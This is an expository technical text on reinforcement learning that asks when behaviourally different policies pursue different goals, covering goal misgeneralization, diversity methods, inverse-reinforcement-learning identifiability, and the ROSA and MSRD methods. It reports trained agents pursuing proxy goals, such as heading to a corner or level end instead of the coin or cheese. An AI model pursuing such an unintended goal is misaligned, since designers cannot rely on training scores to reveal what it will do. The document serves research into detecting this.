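# When do behaviourally different policies pursue different goals?

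## The difference between another way and another aim

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a maze, a football game or a simulated robot body, and receives a numerical score for what happens. A training algorithm then adjusts the program to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Most non-trivial tasks have more than one good solution, so two training runs on the same task can produce programs that score about equally well but behave quite differently. For example, two simulated robots may cover the same ground with different gaits. Sometimes such programs pursue the same goal in different ways, and sometimes training has given them different goals that happen to earn the same score throughout training. These cases can look alike from outside, so telling them apart requires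 carefully defined terms.

### Policies, rewards and returns

A *policy* is the rule by which the program chooses its actions. It maps what the program observes to what it does next, or to probabilities over what it might do next, and today it is usually a trained neural network. The *training reward* is the score. At each step the environment gives out a number r, and the *return* is the sum of these numbers over a run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

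return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35 percent of an immediate one. Training searches for a policy with a high average return.

The reward is part of the training procedure and need not appear in the finished policy, which can act without anyone computing a score. A high return therefore shows only that the policy did what the reward favoured in the situations it met during training. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses the term *distribution shift* for cases where the deployment environment differs significantly from the training environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways a policy can fail under such a shift. In a *capability failure*, the agent no longer does anything sensible,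 while in *goal misgeneralization* it keeps its skills but uses them for an unintended end. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level.

A *diversity method* is a training procedure that looks for several policies which behave differently on one task. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, train their policies one after another. The first maximises return. Each later one maximises return plus α × D, where D measures how far its trajectories (sequences of states and actions) are from those of the most similar earlier policy, and α sets how much that difference counts relative to return. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, instead maximise diversity while requiring every policy to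 stay close to the best achievable reward. Both formulas compare behaviour in the training environment and contain no term for the policy's goal.

### Ends and means

In *The Principles of Psychology*, a book he finished in 1890, the psychologist James (1918) distinguished an end from the way to it by comparing iron filings near a magnet with Romeo on his way to Juliet. With nothing in between, both travel in a straight line. If a card covers the poles of the magnet, the filings press against it forever, but if a wall stands between the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. James called this "the fixed end, the varying means" and took it as the mark of a mind. We can apply his test to a policy without accepting his conclusion about minds, by checking whether the same outcome keeps recurring when circumstances change and the old path no longer leads there.

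A policy's *goal* is the outcome it steers towards across changed circumstances, insofar as one can be attributed to it. Its *strategy* is the means it uses to get there, such as a route, an order of actions, or a division of roles in a team game. Two policies show a *stylistic difference* when they pursue the same outcome in a different manner or by different means. They show a *motivational difference* when they pursue different outcomes, which is visible in their behaviour only in situations where achieving one candidate outcome does not also achieve the other.

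*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every step from one state to the next. A policy's goal and the training reward then have the same mathematical form, so we can compare them to see where they agree. A *proxy goal* is an outcome that coincides with the rewarded one during training but need not do so later.

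### Three policies on a small grid

Take a grid of five cells by five. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell, moves one cell at a time, and earns a reward of 1 on reaching a coin. Throughout training the coin lies in the top-right cell. The shortest way there takes eight moves, four up and four right in any order, which makes 70 possible routes with exactly the same return. Consider three policies that all solve the task:

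| Policy | Rule | Route in training (coin top right) | Route after the change (coin bottom right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Close the vertical distance to the coin, then the horizontal | Up the left edge, then along the top | Along the bottom to the coin |
| B | Close the horizontal distance to the coin, then the vertical | Along the bottom, then up the right edge | Along the bottom to the coin |
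| C | Close the vertical distance to the top-right corner, then the horizontal | Up the left edge, then along the top | Up the left edge, then along the top to the empty corner |

During training, A and B look very different. Each visits nine cells, but they share only the first and the last, which is the least overlap two shortest routes can have. A and C take the same route. They also choose the same move from every other cell of the grid, because going to the coin means going to the corner as long as the coin is there. An observer therefore couldn't tell A and C apart by starting them in different cells.

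Moving the coin to the bottom-right cell puts it on the agent's own row, so A and B both reach it by walking four cells to the right. C climbs the left edge and follows the top row to an empty corner. This reverses the pattern from training, since A and B now take identical steps, while A and C share only the starting cell. With γ = 0.9, A and B each earn a return of about 0.73, and C earns nothing.

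A difference in training behaviour is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference in goals. A and C behave alike in training but have different goals, while A and B behave differently but have the same goal. Measuring how much the policies differ does not help either, because A and B differ as much as the grid permits and A and C do not differ at all.

A better diversity measure would not change this. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, use a very similar grid, with five optimal routes from one corner to the opposite one, to show that common diversity measures rank the routes in ways that people find wrong. Their improved measure ranks them more sensibly, but it is still ranking routes that all end in the same corner.

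A new layout separated A from C, but some layouts are more useful for this than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a layout, or "level", *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. The training grid is non-distinguishing because all 70 shortest routes to the corner are also shortest routes to the coin. A level is *possibly distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the true one. Such a level may still not reveal which goal a particular policy pursues. If the coin is in the top-left cell, for example, C walks over it on the way to its corner. Anyone who recorded only whether the policy touched the coin would mistake C for a coin-seeker, although a corner-seeker that went right first would have missed the coin.

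In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that an agent heading for one object in a small maze stepped on a second, invisible object about 20 percent of the time. They therefore counted an agent that reached one object first in 80 percent of runs as fully preferring it.

Testing a policy on only one changed layout can also make it look more purposeful than it is. Suppose policy D has memorised eight moves, four up and four right, and plays them back whatever it observes. From the usual start, it matches A in training and C once the coin has moved. But D is not seeking the corner. If something pushes the agent down one cell during the climb, C moves up an extra time and still reaches the corner, while D has no fifth upward move and finishes one row short.

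Langosco and colleagues quantified this kind of comparison in a gridworld. They estimated the probability that a trajectory came from an agent pursuing some target cell rather than from a device following a fixed rule. The probability was 0.9999 both for a policy that went to the goal's former location and for one that found the goal wherever it was. It was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random elsewhere. The method needs a full list of candidate goals, which is easy to write down for a small grid but, as they concede, hard for anything large.

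Policy C has real counterparts. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on mazes where the only reward came from a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random instead, the network ignored it and went to the corner.

The grid doesn't show that an end at one level of description can be a means at another. Masood and Doshi-Velez ran their method on two navigation tasks that illustrate this. In one, a barrier stands before a single goal, and the method found both ways round it, which is plainly a difference of means. In the other, any of four destinations earns the reward, and the method found policies for all four. This may be a difference of ends, but a policy that always heads for one destination might instead be steering towards *any* rewarded place, with this one merely its usual choice. Removing that destination would help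 to settle which is true. If the policy then headed for another, the first had been a means. Masood and Doshi-Velez had no reason to run such a test, since they wanted a range of workable options to show a human expert, such as a doctor choosing between treatments.

### Representing the goals that training could have produced

For many uses of diverse policies, the difference between A and C does not matter. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) want a repertoire of solutions so that one still works when another fails. Their example is a forest with several paths, where someone who remembers only the shortest is stuck when it closes. A and B would serve this purpose well without needing different goals, because B still gets through if a wall blocks the left edge of the grid.

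The difference matters to someone who wants a set of policies to represent the different goals that training could have produced. A single training run produces one policy, and which goal it ends up with is partly luck. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in 5×5 mazes, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it sees. They then offered each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. The agents mostly still navigated well, but many preferred the green line and others the yellow gem. This is probably because yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, and each agent had learned to detect the line mainly through one of those two channels. In a later batch of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who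 had trained only that agent could not have told from its training score that it was unusual.

Preferences of this kind are at least partly systematic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape. Some agents had to reach one object and others two in succession. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects in new mazes and fitted a score for each object to each agent's choices. In about 90 percent of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent about choices they had never faced. It is less clear which features agents rely on. Brown and Young found that shape usually guided the choice more than colour, whereas the maze agents of Langosco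 and colleagues mostly went by colour.

Theory also supports this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, relative to how far short of the optimum training is allowed to stop, then some policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level will count as near-optimal. The proof shows that such a policy exists but doesn't establish how likely training is to find it.

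A designer could use a set of policies that covered these possibilities to decide what to test for. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) have the same aim for image classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network may learn to recognise the animal or the background, and its answers on such pictures cannot show which. They argue for keeping as many of the hypotheses that fit the training data as possible, and they look for these by comparing answers on new, unlabelled pictures. They also warn that a classifier and its exact opposite disagree about every picture yet rely on the same features. So even outside the training data, the amount of disagreement between two networks is a poor guide to whether they have learned different things.

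A coin-seeker or a corner-seeker could take any of the 70 routes, so there are at least 140 policies but only 70 behaviours in training. Suppose a diversity method applied to the grid finds A first. If difference is measured by cells shared, B then gets the highest possible score and C gets zero, so anyone who prunes near-duplicates from the set will remove C. The set could grow to 70 members, one for each route, all of them coin-seekers. Corner-seekers might get in by chance, but the diversity term doesn't favour them.

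*Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2020) describes a search that ran out of routes. In a grid world of nine rooms, a search for four policies found four that reached the goal through different doors and rooms, but a search for six found five clearly distinct policies and a near copy of one of them. The paper attributes the limit to the layout of the environment, which is a reasonable explanation for routes. The near copy and the policy it resembled could still have had different goals, and maps of the cells they visited in training would not have shown the difference.

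Evidence about goals has to come from elsewhere. One source is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It has a body of theory, and experiments have applied it to diverse policies. Researchers can also run policies in conditions unlike those of training, or change one feature of the environment and hold the rest fixed, as with the coin. Others use predictions of what a policy will do, or measurements inside the network. Most of the reported diversity is in locomotion, navigation and games, so these areas offer the most cases to test.

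## What theory says behaviour can reveal about reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a policy's behaviour. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and which ones fit depends on how the observer assumes that rewards lead to actions. We therefore can't always tell whether two policies have the same goal by inferring a reward for each and checking whether they match.

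### The rewards that fit a policy

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an environment E as a set of states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a discount factor γ, but no reward. A reward function R then gives each state a number. A policy π is optimal for R if, in every state, its action leads to at least as high an expected return as any other action would. The *feasible reward set*, which they write K(E, π), contains every R for which this is true. Following a theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, they express the condition as an inequality for each action a:

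(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_a is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, P_π is the same table for the policy's own actions, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the policy's expected return from each state. The inequality therefore means that the expected return after the policy's own next step is at least as high as it would be after action a.

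Now suppose that π₁ and π₂ are both optimal in E for the training reward R. Since K(E, π) contains every reward for which π is optimal in E, R is in both K(E, π₁) and K(E, π₂). An agent pursuing only R could therefore follow either policy, so their behaviour in E cannot show that their goals differ.

Policies A and B from the 5×5 grid illustrate this, with the coin as R. Their feasible sets overlap but are not identical. If the top-left cell gave a bonus of one hundredth of the coin's value, A would still be optimal because its route passes through that cell, but B would miss the bonus. A's behaviour is therefore compatible with a small preference for the top-left cell, while B's is not. But A's behaviour gives no reason to believe in that preference, since the coin alone explains it equally well. A and C make the same moves everywhere on the training grid, so their feasible sets there are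 identical even though their goals differ.

A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, belongs to every feasible set because it makes every policy optimal. Any two policies therefore share the constant rewards, and the proof is informative only because the training reward is not constant. Some pairs of policies share no other rewards. For example, suppose a world has two cells, and an agent can stay in its cell or switch. A policy that settles in the left cell and one that settles in the right cell are both optimal only if the cells give the same reward. Their behaviour does show different goals if we assume that each policy is optimal for some non-constant reward. This can't happen with policies that a diversity method has trained to the optimum on one task, because they share that task's reward.

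Trained policies are rarely exactly optimal. To cover near-optimal ones, let K_ε(E, π) contain every reward for which π's return is within ε of the best possible. If two policies are both within ε of the best return on R, then R is in both of these larger sets and the argument works as before. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe early work on inverse reinforcement learning that added similar slack to allow for imperfect behaviour. Rewards must be on a fixed scale, because otherwise dividing any reward by a large enough number would bring every shortfall below ε, and every policy would count as near-optimal for it.

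An observer's conclusion can depend on the amount of slack. Suppose two corridors lead to a coin, one taking eight steps and the other ten, and γ is 0.99. A policy that always takes the longer corridor earns about 2 percent less than the best return. With no slack, the coin alone cannot explain this policy, so the observer has to assume some extra reward in the longer corridor. With 2 percent slack, the coin alone is enough. But with that much slack, the observer could not detect a policy that does seek something in the longer corridor and gives up 2 percent of its return from the coin to get it.

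### When a habit counts as a preference

The proof relies on an agent being indifferent between equally good actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use a model without this indifference. Their agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly:

expected sum of γᵗ (r(s, a) − λ log π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's *entropy*, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and λ sets how much reward the agent will give up for more of it. The best policy for this objective is always

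π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally, and V(s) is the value of the state before choosing. Once the reward, λ, γ and the environment are fixed, so are Q and V, and these determine the policy completely. Two different policies therefore never share a reward in this model. The feasible sets that had to overlap for a strict optimiser now have nothing in common.

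Each policy still fits many rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and v its value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. On a grid of 25 cells with four actions per cell, the reward has 100 numbers. The policy gives 75 independent facts about them, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to one. This leaves 25 numbers free, one value of v for each cell.

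The two models give very different results for an agent at a junction where two equally long corridors lead to the same coin. Suppose one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. A strict optimiser that cares only about the coin could do either. In the entropy-regularised model, a pure coin-seeker would go left half the time, so both policies must have some further preference. If v is the same just inside each corridor, its terms cancel, and for the policy that usually goes left

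r(left) − r(right) = λ log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20λ

For the other policy, the difference is −2.20λ. If v differs between the corridors, 2.20λ is instead the difference in Q, which combines the step's immediate reward with the value the agent expects later.

The size of this preference depends on λ. If the coin is worth 1 and λ is 0.01, going left is worth only 0.022 more than going right. If λ is 1, it is worth 2.2 more. The action frequencies are the same in both cases, so they don't determine λ, which Cao and colleagues treat as known. As λ approaches zero, the implied preference disappears and the model becomes the strict one. A policy that always goes left does not fit the entropy-regularised model, because no finite reward makes the probability of going right exactly zero.

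Whether a difference in behaviour implies a difference in reward therefore depends on the model the observer assumes. Under strict optimality, two equally successful policies never need different rewards, whereas under entropy regularisation any difference in their behaviour, however trivial, requires different rewards. Both conclusions follow from the observer's assumption, so neither is a discovery about the policies.

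Using the objective that trained the policies would not settle this, even where that objective included an entropy bonus. Two runs with the same reward, λ and γ would end with the same policy if both reached the optimum. If their policies differ, at least one run fell short, and a reward inferred by assuming its policy was optimal would partly reflect where its training stopped.

### Different rewards for the same goal

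The rewards an observer infers for two policies may differ only in how they are written down. Amin and Singh call two rewards *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences over four states. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every non-constant reward to run from 0 to 1 before comparing rewards. They call this ambiguity *representational unidentifiability*. The term also covers the constant reward, which no amount of observation can rule out.

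Rescaling the rewards leaves behaviour unchanged only for a strict optimiser. In the entropy-regularised model with λ held fixed, doubling the reward difference between the two corridors would raise the probability of going left from 0.9 to about 0.99. Behaviour would stay the same only if λ doubled too.

*Reward shaping* is a less obvious case. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Over a whole run, the additions come to

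(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every term after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. The total depends only on where the agent started, so no choice of actions can change it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea as raising the reward now and lowering it in the next period.

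Shaping can make a reward look quite different. On the 5×5 grid, let Φ be minus the number of moves still needed to reach the coin. The original function gives reward only at the coin, while the shaped one also gives reward for every step towards it. This extra reward adds up to 8 on any route that reaches the coin, so both functions have the same optimal policies. An observer who compared inferred rewards number by number would find a difference in goals that doesn't exist, and might think that one agent wants the coin and the other values the walk.

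The free function v in the formula of Cao and colleagues works in the same way. Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states in that environment. If the environment's transitions change, that average is no longer the right one and the two rewards may favour different behaviour, so a second environment can help tell them apart.

### Observing an agent in several environments

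Amin and Singh use the term *experimental unidentifiability* for the remaining ambiguity, where two rewards describe different preferences but the environment observed so far does not distinguish them. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows. Moving the walls can reveal that the agent also values y. Another layout can show that it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which indicates roughly how much more it values x.

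They also show that an observer who can set any transition probabilities needs few environments. Their method first puts the states into pairs and lets the agent choose, in each state, between staying there for ever and moving to its partner. Each such environment halves the candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent shows where that state's reward lies between the two extremes. Because one environment can test all the states at once, the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For a 25-cell grid and an error of one hundredth of the full range, this comes to about 17 environments: five to find the best cell, five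 to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

Real experimenters have less control over the environment, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who must choose from a fixed collection of environments. Each time, the observer picks the one that would rule out the largest volume of remaining candidate rewards in the worst case. Amin and Singh prove that this rule does nearly as well as the best possible strategy while using only a logarithmic factor more environments. They also simulated 10×10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of more than a thousand attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

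Under entropy regularisation, two environments are often enough to identify the reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues consider two agents that share a reward but have different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives a set of equations for the reward, with that agent's values v as unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the combined equations either determine the reward up to an added constant or have no solution. If they have no solution, that would show that the two policies do not share a reward, provided that both fit the model. With real data, however, small errors in the estimated probabilities could also leave the equations without an exact solution, so the observer would have to decide how large a mismatch to accept.

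Rolland and colleagues showed how to compute, from the transition probabilities and discount factors, whether the environments "differ enough". They tested this condition on a 100-cell grid where the agent sometimes slipped and made a random move instead of the intended one. Observing optimal agents at two slip rates was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues also proved that some rewards can't be recovered, however many agents are observed, when part of the state, such as wind direction, changes independently of what the agent does. A reward for a north wind would never affect a decision, because the agent can't control the wind. Such a reward makes no difference under the definition of a goal used here, since no policy can steer towards it. They therefore propose the weaker requirement that any reward that fits the observed agents should also produce optimal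 behaviour in the new environment of interest. In their windy grid, observing four agents under different wind patterns was enough to predict optimal behaviour under new patterns, although the reward itself remained unidentified.

These results are hard to apply to trained networks because they assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment in which it is observed. A person or a mouse can make a new plan when the walls move, but a trained network's response to what it observes is fixed by its training. If researchers retrain the network in each new environment, they will only recover the reward they used for retraining. If they leave it unchanged, more environments will help only where the network remains competent. Elsewhere, a capability failure will look like a preference, because the inference assumes that every action is optimal. For example, Policy D, which replays eight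 memorised moves, would appear to have the goal of reaching whatever cell it ended up in.

### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption of competence. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy p(R). They show that any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. Observing the agent in more environments does not solve this problem, since a planner can be wrong in the same way in all of them.

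They wrote about inferring human preferences, but their three simplest examples apply to any deterministic policy π:

| Planner | Reward | Reading of policy A |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs π | Zero everywhere | A wants nothing and moves by habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes in each state, 0 for any other | A wants to make exactly the moves it makes |
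| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes in each state, 0 for any other | A wants to avoid its own moves and always fails |

The reward in the middle row only describes the policy. Every policy has such a reward, so finding one that fits cannot show that the policy has a goal in any interesting sense. The entropy-regularised model also allows this kind of reward. Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s), which is the policy written on a log scale. Every difference between policies counts as a difference in goals if we accept descriptive rewards as goals, and none does if we accept the zero reward.

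Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. Given any sensible planner and reward, a program can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table. Those pairs are therefore never much more complex than the sensible one. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so the explanation that an agent skilfully seeks the coin is about as simple as the explanation that it wants to avoid the coin and is hopeless at it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of human wants and biases would be much more complex than the pairs in the table. This last argument is weaker for a grid policy, because "take a shortest route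 to the coin" is already very short, but even there the sensible account is only about as simple as the others.

Preferring simple rewards is more useful once the observer has fixed the planner. If we assume that A and B are strict optimisers, a reward for the coin alone explains both, without a bonus for the left edge or the bottom row. Under the entropy-regularised model, A and B cannot share a reward, however simple. Rolland and colleagues show that restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few chosen features can also make it identifiable. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two environments were not enough to determine an unrestricted reward, but they were enough to exactly determine a reward built from three features. Someone still has to choose the features, and if they leave out gait or route, for example, neither can appear as a goal. Some experiments make this choice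 explicit by learning separate task and style rewards from data.

Another response is to require that the reward predict behaviour in new situations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, which leaves nothing to predict, but in practice the observer has usually seen only part of it. Suppose we have watched A only with the coin in the top-right cell. If the coin is then moved to the bottom-right cell, a table of A's earlier moves predicts that A will still climb the left edge. The coin reward, combined with competent planning, correctly predicts that A will walk along the bottom row. This test does not work for C, because its table of moves and its preference for the corner give the same prediction wherever the coin is. Separating them would take a change that stops C's usual route from reaching the corner.

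Prediction also can't rule out the reversed pair, because an inept coin-avoider behaves exactly like a skilled coin-seeker in every situation. Ruling it out requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a premise about which rewards or planners are reasonable that observation alone can't supply. For a trained policy, the natural assumption is that it is reasonably competent at whatever it pursues. Training gives this some support, because it favoured policies that reliably reached a rewarded outcome. The assumption is weakest in situations far from those of training, where candidate goals are also most likely to call for different behaviour.

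### Diversity as a response to uncertainty about reward

All of these approaches look for a single reward behind each policy. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue that diverse behaviour can be a rational response to not knowing which reward is correct. Their training method, ROSA, starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. It draws n actions from the policy, finds the highest score among them under each possible reward, and trains the policy to maximise the average of these scores. An agent that always chose the same action would do well under one reward and badly under the others, so the best policy spreads its choices. If there are m equally likely reward functions, each rewarding a different action, the best policy chooses each of those actions with probability 1/m for any n of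 two or more. Unlike a policy trained with an entropy bonus, the best policy under ROSA never chooses an action that is bad under every possible reward.

In the two-corridor example, suppose an agent believes with probability 0.9 that only the left corridor has the reward, and with probability 0.1 that only the right one does. By the formula GX-Chen and colleagues derived, it should go left with probability 0.9 when n = 2 and 0.75 when n = 3. So a policy that goes left nine times in ten could be an indifferent optimiser, an agent that prefers left by 2.20λ, or one trained to allow for a 10 percent chance that the reward is on the right.

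GX-Chen and colleagues developed the method for single choices, such as a language model's answer to a question, not for long sequences of actions. In one experiment they trained a model on mathematics problems with four rewards, each given for a correct answer within a different range of lengths. Standard training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. The model trained with ROSA produced answers in all four ranges without losing accuracy. We could describe this model as serving four goals, one for each preferred length, or as having the single goal of answering correctly and several ways of doing so. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that when each reward is given for one particular correct answer, adding the rewards together gives an ordinary reward for any correct answer.

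Their proposal is a way to train policies and does not reveal the goals of policies that already exist. It could help a designer who wants behaviour to reflect several possible rewards, if those rewards favour different actions. On the 5×5 training grid, a designer unsure whether the reward is for the coin or the corner would gain nothing from it, because any shortest route earns both rewards and there is no reason for the policy to vary its route.

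## Experiments that infer rewards from diverse behaviour

Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that all demonstrators pursue the same reward. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja et al., 2020) drops this assumption. Its method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), takes demonstrations of one task done in different ways and splits each demonstrator's reward into a shared part and an individual part. This split resembles the distinction between goal and style, so we might hope to use MSRD to find out whether diverse policies share a goal.

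### How MSRD splits a reward

For demonstrators who use strategy i, MSRD models the reward as

Rᵢ = R_task + αᵢSᵢ

R_task is the same for all strategies, Sᵢ is a reward specific to strategy i, and αᵢ is a weight. In tennis, for example, R_task might reward winning and Sᵢ might reward coming to the net after a serve. R_task and each Sᵢ are separate neural networks.

The networks learn through an existing procedure called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). For each strategy, the algorithm trains a policy πᵢ to imitate the demonstrations and a *discriminator* to tell the policy's actions from the demonstrator's. The discriminator's estimate that action a in state s came from a demonstrator is

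D(s, a) = exp(Rᵢ(s, a)) / (exp(Rᵢ(s, a)) + πᵢ(a|s))

The discriminator can improve only by changing the reward, Rᵢ. It raises Rᵢ for what the demonstrators do and lowers it for what the policy does instead. The policy then trains on the new reward, which makes it behave more like the demonstrators, and the cycle repeats.

MSRD adds a penalty of αᵢ times the average size of Sᵢ over the states and actions that policy πᵢ visits. R_task has no penalty, so the total penalty is lower when R_task contains whatever the strategies have in common and Sᵢ contains only the rest.

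Chen and colleagues describe a larger αᵢ as giving the strategy more influence and therefore a heavier penalty. In their formula these effects cancel, because the strategy contributes αᵢSᵢ to the reward and the penalty is the average size of that product. Doubling αᵢ and halving Sᵢ therefore changes neither. αᵢ may affect how smoothly training runs, but it doesn't determine how much of the reward goes to the shared part.

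### Results on pendulums, hoppers and table tennis

Chen and colleagues first tested MSRD on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart balances a pole and earns more reward the closer the pole is to upright. In the other, a one-legged robot called Hopper earns reward for forward speed. They used diversity methods to create the demonstrators. One method gave a policy a bonus for visiting states that revealed which strategy it was using, and another gave a bonus for choosing different actions from the other strategies in the same state. They selected 20 pole-balancing strategies, which mostly held the pole at different angles, and two Hopper gaits, a hop and a crawl.

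They then compared the inferred rewards with the true ones:

| Correlation with the true reward | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward, pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task reward, Hopper | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Strategy reward, pendulum (mean of 20) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Strategy reward, hop | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Strategy reward, crawl | 0.93 | 0.82 |

MSRD has a large advantage on the pendulum's task reward but a much smaller one on Hopper's. The evidence on strategy rewards, where AIRL learned a separate reward from each strategy's demonstrations, is weaker. The difference between 0.779 and 0.635 has a p-value of 0.043 in a one-tailed test, which would be about 0.09 in a two-tailed one. The strategy rewards did distinguish most strategies, since 16 of the 20 were highest for their own strategy's behaviour.

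The conditions of these tests favoured MSRD. Chen and colleagues trained the demonstrators on a task reward plus a weighted diversity bonus, which is the form MSRD fits, and used the bonus as the "true" strategy preference. They also told the algorithm which strategy each demonstration came from. The results show that MSRD can recover a shared part and an individual part when both exist, but not what it would find in policies that have no shared part.

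The human data came from table tennis. Ten students guided a robot arm by hand through three strokes (push, slice and topspin), each on the forehand and the backhand. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83 percent of the balls fed to it, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90 percent. Because the true rewards were unknown, Chen and colleagues tested the inferred task reward by editing successful demonstrations so that the ball appeared not to have been returned. The average task reward fell from 1.476 to 1.284, which suggests that it depended partly on whether the ball was returned. But the experimenters told the students which stroke to play and kept only successful returns that resembled it. The shared task was therefore part of the instructions, and playing a slice was not evidence that a student preferred slices.

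Later work by the same group did not require strategy labels, a requirement that *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2022) calls a "strong assumption". *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) introduced FLAIR, which first tries to reproduce each new demonstration by mixing policies it has already learned. It adds a new strategy only if the mixture is too far from the demonstration and a newly trained policy comes closer. Given 100 demonstrations in sequence, it settled on about eleven strategies. These are distinct behaviours, because FLAIR measures closeness by the states visited. It would treat policies A and C from the 5×5 grid as one strategy, although A seeks the coin and C the corner.

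Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues ran MSRD again on ten demonstrations per task. Its policies received slightly more reward than AIRL's on a pendulum but less on a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walker. These demonstrators also came from a diversity method, so MSRD's advantage over AIRL is inconsistent even on the kind of demonstrators it was designed for.

### Why MSRD always finds a shared reward

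We can split any set of rewards into a shared part and individual remainders by choosing any function as the shared part and subtracting it from each reward. MSRD therefore returns a shared reward whether or not the policies have a common goal. The sizes of the parts might still be informative, with a large R_task and small strategy terms indicating a common goal. Chen and colleagues interpret their pendulum results this way, taking the larger task reward as a sign that the demonstrators prioritised the task.

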